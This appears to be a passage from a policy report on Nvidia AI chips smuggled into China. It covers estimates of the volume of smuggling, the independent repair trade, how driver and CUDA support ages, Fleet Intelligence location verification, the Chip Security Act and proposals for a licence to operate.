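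The two restrictions also had different opponents. The mining limiter faced miners around the world and a software industry competing to serve them. The licence refusal affected a small number of companies in one country, and the reports date from only the first months, so they do not show that a licence check cannot be removed from a driver. The driver runs on the customer's computer. If the licence server does too, the customer controls both ends of the exchange, and the check holds only as long as the customer cannot forge a licence or alter the driver. A check in the kernel modules that Nvidia now publishes would have less protection than the mining limiter did, because owners already run edited versions of those modules.

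Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing policy, has argued that software or firmware can achieve some of what people want from mechanisms built into chips, but he cautions that it is easier to tamper with than hardware. Nvidia's experience supports both points. It introduced virtual-GPU licensing without designing new chips for it, and customers who want to stay on good terms with Nvidia will pay for the licences. Miners, who did not care about staying on good terms, defeated the mining limiter with ordinary software.

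The limiter first failed with driver 470.05, which the RTX 3060 accepted because Nvidia had signed it. A more tamper-resistant chip would have accepted the driver too.

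## Running diverted chips without updates, support or official repair

Nvidia usually responds to reports of smuggling by saying that smuggled chips are hardly worth having. In July 2025, after reports that $1 billion worth of its chips had entered China despite American restrictions, the company called data centres built with such chips a "losing proposition", according to KrASIA's *Nvidia disavows support for smuggled chips*. A year later a spokesperson said that "any diverted products would have no service, support, or updates", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. Buyers evidently disagree, because some of them pay about twice the official price. Independent shops in China already repair the chips, and anyone can download Nvidia's drivers. Losing Nvidia's help hurts these owners, mainly when chips break, but probably much less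 than switching the chips off would.

Nvidia's contracts already exclude many of these owners from its help. Its paid *GPU Expert Support* is not transferable and ends when the product passes to someone else, so the buyer of a smuggled chip would have no claim to it even if the original buyer had paid.

### How many chips are affected

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures each chip by how many 8-bit calculations it can do per second, so one newer chip counts as several H100s. It estimates the number of physical chips at 466,000, with an interval of 211,000 to 1.086 million.

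Epoch reached the figure by estimating the same quantity in two ways. It began with a list of alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and journalists' investigations, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for allegations that might be false or overstated and chips that might never have reached China. Then it scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling had been detected. This gave a median of 530,000.

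The other calculation started from the Chinese market. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, a method it took from CNAS. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It added an allowance for companies that smuggle their own chips without a middleman, and got a median of 700,000. The final estimate combines the two results and gives more weight to the one based on the list of diversions.

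The weakest part of Epoch's estimate is the share of smuggling that becomes known. The main text puts it at 10 to 80 per cent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the total in Epoch's list of diversions, and neither had been proven in court. In one, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inspections found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

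A later estimate is higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. Tom's Hardware converted this to 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by dividing by each chip's rated power. The number of chips would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for servers and cooling.

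Nvidia calls the problem "a drop in the bucket" and estimates from recent court cases that less than 0.5 per cent of its controlled products are diverted. That figure is probably too low, because court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. Epoch's median estimate is that diverted chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

### Evidence that the chips work

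Epoch counted chips that smugglers moved to China, but those chips may not be running. There is much less direct evidence of smuggled chips in use. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 of these chips in October 2026. Lava found them through DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia monitoring program that outsiders can sometimes reach without a password. Their operator was therefore using Nvidia's own tools to monitor them, with or without Nvidia's help. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were.

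Training a large model would be a harder test than running 32 chips. Tom's Hardware reported in July 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on "potentially smuggled" Blackwell chips. An earlier report made a similar claim about DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, but *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'* (Alleyne, 2025) described it as unverified. If either claim is right, a leading Chinese laboratory trained a large model without official support.

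Buyers of diverted chips know that Nvidia won't help them, but they still pay well above the manufacturer's price because they expect the chips to earn back the extra money. Epoch puts typical resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case on its list, about 2,000 chips that would have cost $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million by November 2026.

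A lender seems to have made the same judgement. GSMinfo's *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, describes a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Shanghai that served as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Nobody has established how the rack got there.

High prices count against Nvidia's claim that running the chips makes no economic sense, but they don't prove that the chips run as reliably as supported ones. A company with no legal source of B200s might pay double even for chips that broke down often, because it would otherwise have none.

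### The repair trade

Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a faulty GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years. It can't legally do this for restricted products in China. By mid-2025 about a dozen small companies were repairing them instead, according to two of those companies, both in Shenzhen, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. Chinese law allows people to buy, sell and repair the chips.

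One of the Shenzhen companies grew out of a business that had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years. Its owners began working on AI chips in late 2024 and were soon repairing up to 500 a month, mostly H100s and A100s. They test their repairs in a room that imitates a customer's data centre and has space for 256 servers. They charge 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair. The other company used to rent out GPUs. It can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10 per cent of the GPU's original price. Epoch's list of cases implies a manufacturer's price of around $25,000 for an H100, so the second company would charge about $2,500 to repair one, which is within the first company's range.

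Repair work includes testing software, fixing fans, diagnosing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent shops that salvage replacement parts from dead boards, and others that modify banned GPUs to hold more memory than Nvidia's own versions.

These skills have limits. On an H100 the memory sits in the same package as the processor, so it is much harder to replace than the separate memory chips on a gaming card. If the processor itself fails, the owner needs another H100. A liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs, like the one in Shanghai, also has many parts that a small shop may not be able to get.

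### Repairs needed and repairs available

Industry sources told Reuters, in an article carried by BNN Bloomberg, that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. Applying that range to Epoch's count of physical chips gives a rough idea of the demand for repairs, though neither Epoch nor the repair companies made this calculation.

| Smuggled chips, Epoch's estimate | Repairs a month, if each chip needs one every five years | Repairs a month, if each chip needs one every two years |
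|---|---|---|
| Low: 211,000 | 3,500 | 8,800 |
| Median: 466,000 | 7,800 | 19,400 |
| High: 1,086,000 | 18,100 | 45,300 |

The two Shenzhen companies could together repair 700 chips a month. If all twelve companies matched the larger one, they could repair 6,000 a month, enough only for the lowest figure in the table. If the other ten matched the smaller one, the total would be 2,700, which is not enough for any of the figures.

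The shortage was probably less severe in practice. More than half of the chips in Epoch's median estimate arrived in 2025, so most of those wouldn't need repair until 2027 or later. The repair shops, which were profitable and had unmet demand, have also had time to grow since mid-2025. But they also repair A100s that Chinese companies bought legally before the September 2022 ban, and these are now the oldest chips.

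The repair interval is also uncertain, because people in the repair trade mainly see chips that have failed. Published records of training runs would not easily settle it, because they usually count interruptions. One faulty GPU can interrupt a job that uses thousands, but so can a software bug, a loose cable or a failed network switch, and some GPU errors disappear after a restart. Multiplying Epoch's count by an interruption rate would therefore greatly overestimate the number of dead chips.

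Owners who can't get a repair can still keep most of their capacity for a while. If first failures were spread evenly over the third, fourth and fifth years, an owner of 1,000 new chips would lose none in the first two years and about 333 in the third. Owners could also buy spares in advance or combine working chips from several damaged servers, although this gets harder as more chips fail.

### How a saved driver ages

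Software ages more predictably than hardware because Nvidia publishes the dates when driver support ends. It releases data-centre drivers in numbered series called branches. According to Nvidia's *Driver Lifecycle*, a production branch gets quarterly bug fixes and security updates for one year, and a long-term branch gets them for three years. Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists June 2026 as the end of support for the long-term branch R535, and June 2028 for its successor, R580.

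An owner who saves one driver release and never gets another misses every later fix, even while the vendor still supports that branch. Missing security fixes matter most to a cloud company that runs customers' programs on its machines, because one customer might use a known flaw to reach another's data. A laboratory that runs only its own models on a closed network faces less risk.

Some fixes also need new firmware. In one case, a small processor on the chip was sending updates to the security processor every 20 milliseconds. Nvidia's notes for driver 580.126.16 describe a temporary driver fix that cut the updates to one an hour, and a lasting fix in the firmware. An owner using an older saved copy of the software would have neither fix.

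An old driver also limits which new programs will run. Programs built for an older version of CUDA keep working on newer drivers. A program built for a newer version may not run on an older driver, depending on whether the two belong to the same major version, such as CUDA 12 or CUDA 13. The table combines the rules in Nvidia's *Minor Version Compatibility* and *Forward Compatibility*.

| Program and driver | Does it run? | Main limits |
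|---|---|---|
| Older program, newer driver | Yes | Few |
| Newer program, older driver, same major version | Yes, with driver 525 or later for CUDA 12, or 580 or later for CUDA 13 | Some new functions fail, and the driver can't compile newer PTX |
| Newer program, driver from an earlier major version | Only with Nvidia's compatibility package | Mainly data-centre GPUs, and only some driver branches |

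The compatibility package contains newer versions of libcuda and the driver's compilers, which run on top of the older kernel module. This is an exception to the rule that all parts of the driver must come from the same release. Nvidia offers the package because many data centres avoid changing drivers, since they have to test each new one thoroughly.

With the package, an owner who keeps an old kernel module and firmware to avoid a rule can still run newer CUDA programs. In late November 2026, the package for CUDA 13.5 still worked with R535, five months after Nvidia stopped supporting that branch. It did not work with R570 or R590, although the package for CUDA 13.4 had worked with both. Nvidia could make old kernel modules less useful by dropping more branches from the package, but this would also force its cautious, law-abiding customers to upgrade.

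Refusing to supply updates has little effect while the package is so easy to get. Nvidia keeps copies in a public directory on its website, and Anaconda's *cuda-compat* page offers a version repackaged by third parties.

### When PyTorch stops running on an old driver

PyTorch's move to CUDA 13 in 2026 shows how long an owner can go without a new driver. PyTorch's *Transitioning PyPI CUDA wheels to CUDA 13.0 as the stable (Release 2.11)* announced that the default install of version 2.11 would be built for CUDA 13. That build needs driver 580 or later, so it won't find the GPU on an older driver unless the owner adds the compatibility package. At first, owners could choose a CUDA 12 build instead.

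PyTorch then withdrew those copies in stages. PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* (2026) scheduled the removal of its CUDA 12.8 builds for April 2026. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) announced that version 2.14 would be the last with any ready-made CUDA 12 copy, and that the daily test versions would lose theirs on 7 September 2026. From version 2.15, people who need CUDA 12 have to compile PyTorch themselves. The project still tests one CUDA 12 source build to catch breakages.

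Nvidia's general rule is that a CUDA 12 program can run on driver 525, which dates from late 2022. Someone who saved that driver when it came out could have used a ready-made copy of the latest PyTorch until about September 2026, nearly four years later, though with some features missing. After that, they could compile newer versions themselves, use the compatibility package if it supported their driver branch, or stay on PyTorch 2.14. That might be enough for a company that only runs existing models, but new models often need features from newer versions.

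These workarounds can be confusing without help from Nvidia. *Request for clarification*, a mid-2026 post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes a user's attempt to run PyTorch on an A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. The machine had driver 550.54.14, from early 2024. PyTorch versions 2.11 to 2.13 worked with the compatibility packages for CUDA 13.0 and 13.1, but with the packages for 13.2 and 13.3, PyTorch failed as soon as it tried to count the GPUs.

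A reply pointed out that 550 was a "new feature" branch, which the packages don't officially support. This explains the failures but not why the earlier packages worked. Another reply claimed that a driver from the CUDA 12.4 period could run only programs built for 12.4 or earlier, but Nvidia's documentation contradicts this. The user could still run that year's PyTorch on a driver more than two years old by staying with the 13.1 package, but had to find this combination by trial and error.

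Nvidia also eventually ends support for older chips. CUDA 13 dropped support for GPU architectures older than Turing, including the V100, which launched in 2017. The A100 and H100 are still supported, so most diverted chips are not yet affected.

### Blocked downloads in Russia

Tom's Hardware's *Intel Quietly Resumes Russia Support, Unblocks Software Downloads* (2023) relays Russian media reports that Intel stopped people in Russia from downloading drivers and other software from its website on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The block seems to have depended on the location of the user's internet address. Russian users got around it by using VPNs to appear to be elsewhere, or found copies on forums and file-sharing networks.

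Sources told Tom's Hardware that Intel restored access late that year. The company said that providing driver updates was part of its warranty obligations and that it was complying with sanctions. Russian reporters found that they still had to use Intel's automatic update tool, because downloading a driver directly required an account they could not create from a Russian address. Nothing in the reports suggests that the block stopped machines from working.

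Nvidia's drivers were briefly unavailable in Russia and Belarus on 23 October 2024. *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates for users from Russia* (Volokita, 2024) relayed complaints that users could not download drivers from Nvidia's website or its app for gaming cards without a VPN. Access returned within a day. www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* attributed the failure to a probable technical error, but Nvidia did not comment. The interruption was too short to show whether a long block would have hurt anyone.

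Users in Russia could get around Intel's download block with a copied driver, but a copied driver could not renew the virtual-GPU licences that lapsed there in 2022. If Nvidia blocked driver downloads in China as Intel did in Russia, the block would also affect its lawful customers, who need drivers for the chips Washington allows them to buy. To cut off only the diverted chips, Nvidia would have to identify them. The Fleet Intelligence software could help it identify customers' machines, but people with smuggled chips have no reason to install it.

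### What withholding costs now and after three years

Someone who has just bought a diverted H100 pays almost nothing extra for software, because they can use the same drivers and libraries as a lawful owner, as long as that software doesn't check the chip's location. The main loss is the warranty. If a third of the chips fail within three years, as in the earlier example, and a shop can fix each one for $2,800, the average repair cost across all the chips is about $930 per chip.

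The cost rises sharply if many failed chips are beyond repair. Suppose the shop can fix only half of them, and each replacement costs $50,000, twice the manufacturer's price. The average cost over three years is then about $8,800 per chip, nearly all of it for replacements. This estimate depends on an assumed failure pattern and share beyond repair, but it suggests that spare chips matter much more to an owner than the price of repairs.

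The difference in repair costs may narrow after three years, because a lawful owner's normal warranty has usually ended by then. But the lawful owner can still buy official repairs and support, while the owner of diverted chips has to rely on independent shops and a shrinking supply of spare chips.

By then, software becomes a bigger problem only if the owner has been unable to get new versions. A saved long-term driver would be at or past the end of its support and have years of unpatched security holes. PyTorch's recent history suggests that its prebuilt versions might work for about another year. After that, engineers would have to build their own versions and find combinations that worked. Five engineers working on this full-time, at an illustrative salary of $300,000 each, would cost an owner of 10,000 chips $150 per chip each year, and an owner of 100 chips $15,000 per chip.

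Losing support is therefore a serious penalty for a small owner, and for anyone who can't replace broken chips. A large owner can spread the engineering costs over many chips and buy spares. An owner who would lose $50,000 worth of work by switching off a diverted chip would keep it running even if replacements and repairs cost $8,800.

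## Making vendor software conditional on location and licence checks

Nvidia's threat to withhold updates from smuggled chips has little force while anyone can download the same drivers and libraries. To strengthen it, Nvidia would have to supply some of its software only to chips verified to be in a permitted location. It already has most of the technology for this. Its Fleet Intelligence service can verify a chip's identity and estimate its location, and its virtual-GPU driver can turn CUDA off when a licence is missing. Nvidia hasn't yet combined these features. Fleet Intelligence reports on a chip but doesn't stop it from working, and the law that Congress is close to passing would probably not change that.

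### How Fleet Intelligence checks a chip

The customer installs a program, called an agent, on each server and enrols it with Nvidia. The agent streams data about the chips to an online service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

On Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, the service also uses attestation to check that each chip is genuine. The agent requests measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs with a key that Nvidia can recognise as its own. Nvidia's attestation service compares the signed measurements with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. The check runs every day, or whenever the operator requests it.

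This would make some known tricks harder. American prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame. A replica has no key to sign with, and an owner couldn't present the same chip at two sites without its identity appearing twice. But Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer attestation on Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, so Nvidia has to rely on what the agent reports for them. An owner could in principle run an edited agent that keeps reporting chips after they have left the building.

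Attestation shows which chip is answering but not where it is. To estimate that, Nvidia measures how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be:

**greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2**

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in China, because even Hainan, China's southern island, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed one up. A computer in Malaysia could forward the message to a chip in Shanghai, but the extra journey would delay the reply. If the reply needs the chip's signature, the computer couldn't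 answer for the chip either.

The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip's reply would have to reach a server there within about one millisecond to show that the chip was still in Vietnam. Network equipment and the chip's own signing could easily take longer than that. Supporters of tracking therefore want servers close to the main data centres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that this would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, about the price of a few racks of Nvidia's latest chips.

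Nvidia's own location estimates seem fairly coarse. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes them as about as accurate as locating a device by its IP address, which is usually enough to identify the country.

The service also includes unmeasured locations. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, operators assign each machine to a "compute zone", which may be a data centre or a country. An auditor who relied on that label would be trusting the operator to report the location accurately.

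### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia first presented the software as a convenience for its customers. TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated location checks and planned to offer them as an optional update, starting with Blackwell. That month Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring fleets of GPUs, which it said could help operators track power use, overheating and failing parts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that smugglers could decline to install it.

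The service became generally available in May 2026. By early November, Nvidia had made enrolment a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software, and that it had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol.

The requirement for cloud companies outside the United States followed on 30 November and covers neoclouds. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that they will use the tool to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. It gave no starting date and did not say exactly how it would verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud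 esteri* (2026).

Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is enough to show the agent works in ordinary use, but it is a small part of what Nvidia has sold. The figure doesn't show how many of the covered GPUs support attestation, or whether anyone has tried to spoof the location check.

### When a chip stops reporting

An owner can use one command to stop the agent from sending data. Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent's manual, explains that "unenrolling" a machine deletes its credentials and the addresses of Nvidia's servers, and that the agent then sends nothing until someone enrols the machine again. Nvidia recommends this for retiring a machine or fixing a login problem. An owner can also stop the agent from running, or run it offline and save the data to a file. The agent is separate from the driver and firmware, so the chip keeps computing in all these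 cases.

Nvidia has not announced any enforcement procedures or penalties for the customer in that case, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It is also hard to tell why a GPU has stopped reporting, because operators of large clusters constantly repair, reinstall and retire machines. If 1 per cent of the 100,000 enrolled GPUs were silent on a given day, Nvidia would have 1,000 to ask about, and most would probably have an innocent explanation.

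The closest precedent is Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for smuggling. Nvidia's general counsel put the company on a no-sale list after Nvidia could not carry out some shipment inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). This stopped Megaspeed from buying more chips but did not affect those already delivered.

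Locating a chip and stopping it therefore take different software, and there are several possible arrangements in between:

| Arrangement | What a silent or misplaced chip does | What the owner faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Keeps running | Undisclosed; Nvidia could refuse further sales |
| Location signals under the Chip Security Act | Keeps running | The vendor reports credible evidence of diversion |
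| Updates only for chips that pass a check | Keeps running on old software | No new features, unless someone passes on a copy |
| Licence check in the driver, as with virtual GPUs | Slows down, then stops running CUDA | Renewing the licence or altering the driver |
| Licence check in firmware, as in Petrie's design | Does not compute | Getting a licence or attacking the hardware |

The first two rows can still matter to a company that wants to keep doing business with Nvidia. A cloud company that bought 5,000 chips and enrolled 4,000 would have to account for the other 1,000. But a chip that a smuggler has already delivered to a customer has no agent on it, and that customer doesn't care about partner status.

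### The Chip Security Act and a licence to operate

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised bill's central requirement: within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require any covered chip sent abroad to have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted it. The 2025 version allowed 180 days.

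The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism, which need not be software. It can be a location signal from the chip, or a periodic inspection or stocktake. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" visits could be predictable, which would give an owner time to move incriminating equipment. Her objection is fair, because the fake servers described in the prosecutors' allegations would work best when the smugglers knew that inspectors were coming.

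The committee's text also applies only when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would do little about a chip already installed in a Chinese data centre.

The act's prospects improved in late 2026. By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained it, along with two other measures against chip exports to China. The Trump administration had discussed the three measures with lawmakers without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, agreed to include them. Eastland reported that the measures had changed little and that congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. Congress still had to pass the bill, which it has done every year for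 half a century.

Scott gave his approval shortly before he opened a Senate Banking Committee hearing with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. He said the chips had leaked out "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". In his prepared testimony, he offered Fleet Intelligence as part of the solution, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. If Huang's description of the supply chain is right, a requirement on Nvidia's direct customers will miss much of the smuggling unless they pass it on to their own buyers.

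Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Infobae's account of an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The bill could make a diverted chip useless to whoever had it, whereas the Chip Security Act would only reveal the chip's location.

How useless an unlicensed chip would be depends on details that Foster has not yet set out. A check in the firmware of new chips would be much harder to evade than one in the driver. The phrase "before connecting" is also ambiguous, since a check that applied only when a chip joined a network would not affect an isolated cluster. Someone would also have to decide how long a licence lasts, because a five-year licence would hardly constrain a smuggler, but if licences lasted only a day, a lawful data centre could be shut down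 whenever the licensing system failed.

### Why install an update that adds a rule?

Nobody with a diverted chip would install a location check for its own sake. A vendor could bundle the check with something the owner wants, such as faster libraries or support for new kinds of models. The owner then has to choose between taking both and going without, unless they can separate the two. This gives a simple way to measure what a bundle achieves:

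**cost of refusing = the lower of the value of the features and the cost of getting them without the check**

In an invented example, an approved owner and the holder of a diverted chip each have a chip that will do another $50,000 worth of work. A new library would make each chip 10 per cent faster, which is worth $5,000. Passing the location check costs the approved owner $2,000 in paperwork and staff time, so they install the library and gain $3,000 overall. The diverted chip would fail the check and stop working, so its holder forgoes the $5,000 and keeps running the old software, as they would on any similar figures.

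The loss may be even smaller if the holder can remove the check from the library. Paying engineers $10 million to do this would come to $1,000 per chip for a holder with 10,000 chips, and other holders could avoid even that expense if someone published the modified library. Bundling therefore works best with features that holders can't copy, because they run on the vendor's servers or sit in firmware that holders can't alter.

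Fleet Intelligence is a weak bundle by this standard. Many of its health checks come from DCGM and GPUd, open-source tools that anyone can install without enrolling. The operator of the banned chips that Lava found on China Telecom's network was already using Nvidia's DCGM Exporter. Nvidia adds some features on its own servers, including new checks based on faults it sees across many customers, and it plans to add models that predict failures. These would be hard to copy, but an owner can run a cluster without them.

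Nvidia has had more success bundling the software with chips through its partner programme, because future GPUs, unlike software, can't be pirated. This works only on companies that buy from Nvidia openly, though it may make them more careful about who they resell to.

A stronger arrangement would combine Fleet Intelligence with the licence system that Nvidia sells for virtual GPUs. A chip would attest to its identity, servers would time its replies to check its location, and a licence server would issue a licence for, say, 30 days. A new version of CUDA would stop working when the licence ran out. Copies of the software would also need a new licence every month. The weak point would be the licence check, which an owner could try to remove if it ran on the host computer.

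Chips already in use would still have the old, unconditional software. People could run current versions of PyTorch on the late-2022 driver for nearly four years, so a check added to CUDA today might take years to hurt anyone who refused it. With new chips, though, the vendor can add the check before selling them and never release software without it.

Bundling the check with security fixes also has a drawback for lawful owners, because cautious ones might put off the whole release and leave their systems exposed. Nvidia could avoid this by issuing the fixes separately for older versions, but then holders of diverted chips could use those fixes too. Sony faced a similar problem in 2010, when PlayStation 3 owners who wanted to keep Linux had to give up online play, but the stakes were lower because few of them used the console for business.

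### The backdoor dispute

Nvidia's main public objection is on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in control for disabling a chip would be a permanent flaw and "a gift to hackers". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that he compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages, which failed amid public opposition and security flaws.

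The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that supports the act, replied in *The Chip Security Act* that location signals don't have these dangers. A location check measures only a signal's travel time, whereas the Clipper Chip exposed the content of messages. The software could be open to inspection and under the owner's control, and it would be unable to turn the chip off.

The group also claims that the act forbids kill switches, which overstates the clause it quotes from the 2025 bill. The clause only bars reading the act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. A vendor could still add one voluntarily, and a later law such as Foster's could require one.

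The reply is convincing as far as locating chips goes, but it also means that a smuggler can remove the software, because the owner controls it. Taking that control away from the owner would make the check harder to evade, but would also bring it closer to what Reber was warning about. Anyone proposing a licence to operate would need a good answer to his warning, because an attacker who took over the licensing system could refuse licences to every data centre that depended on it. Long licences and a grace period, like the 24 hours Nvidia gives its virtual-GPU customers, would reduce the danger but would also let diverted chips run for longer.

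The semiconductor industry also questioned whether tracking would work. In July 2025 its trade bodies asked Congress for a full technical review before passing any law. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Foster says that Nvidia's technical staff told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

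Nvidia later began requiring its customers to use a location tool, which supports Foster's account and makes it hard for the company to argue that the tool is infeasible. Researchers had already demonstrated location checks on H100s using ordinary Google cloud servers. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, concluded that location signals were also the cheapest of the act's options, according to Infobae. Nobody has published a test of whether the tool can withstand a determined smuggler on the scale the act would require.

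Around the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia's executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The US government had just agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, after a halt that Nvidia said had cut its revenue forecast by roughly $8 billion. Reber published his denial in both Chinese and English.

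The fear behind this is that foreign buyers will stop trusting American chips and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. The Center for AI Safety answers that without tracking, Washington would have to block exports to whole regions where smuggling is common, which would drive away more buyers than a location check would. That seems plausible for Malaysia or Thailand, where companies want Nvidia's chips and mostly have no reason to hide where they keep them. The argument applies less to sales to China itself, but those now matter less to Nvidia, which has told investors to expect no revenue there. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026.

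### The seller as enforcer

All of these arrangements depend on a company that earns money from every chip it sells, including those that end up with smugglers. The investigative group C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, so cutting off one suspicious customer could cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales. According to the Center for AI Safety, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and others have said that companies ignore smuggling because it is profitable.

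In June 2025, Nvidia's legal department put Megaspeed, a customer it couldn't fully inspect, on the company's no-sale list. That November, chief executive Jensen Huang said in an interview that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang testified he learned of the listing only later and that his statements had been truthful. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying. On either account, Huang was publicly reassuring people about diversion after his own company had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

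House members who questioned Huang and the general counsel that week left doubting Nvidia's controls. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the controls resembled those of a company making chips for video games, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). On 30 November, before those sessions, Nvidia had announced a new chief compliance officer post, reporting to both Huang and the board. IANS reported that Nvidia was looking to hire from outside the company.

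Nvidia does have some reasons to enforce the rules. While its chips are scarce, refusing to sell to a smuggler costs it little, because it can sell the same chips to someone else. That would change if supply caught up with demand. Nvidia also risks tighter export limits if smuggling continues, and it announced the neocloud requirement the day before Huang's first closed-door session with House members. The timing suggests that political pressure was a major reason for the announcement.

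The vendor's discretion therefore matters. As the Center for AI Safety describes the Chip Security Act, companies would hold the location data and tell the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A vendor that wanted to keep a customer could set a high bar for what counted as credible. Commerce Department audits would limit that discretion if auditors could compare the vendor's sales records with the chips that were reporting. Operating licences would limit it much more if a regulator issued them, because a chip would stop working when its licence expired, whether or not the vendor wanted to keep the customer.

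## Moving the work to chips with other software

If an Nvidia chip needs a licence to run, moving the model to a Huawei or AMD chip doesn't change that. But if the software is portable, the owner loses less by giving the Nvidia chip up, because the work can continue elsewhere. By late 2026, ordinary PyTorch code could run on several makers' chips, and Chinese companies had trained very large models on Huawei's. That training took big engineering teams, though, and some buyers in China were still paying double for smuggled Nvidia chips.

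Switching also helps only if the rule doesn't cover the new chip. AMD is an American company, and the US government also restricts exports of its best AI chips to China. A cloud company in Europe that disliked Nvidia's terms could buy from AMD, but someone in China with diverted chips would more likely turn to Huawei's Ascend chips.

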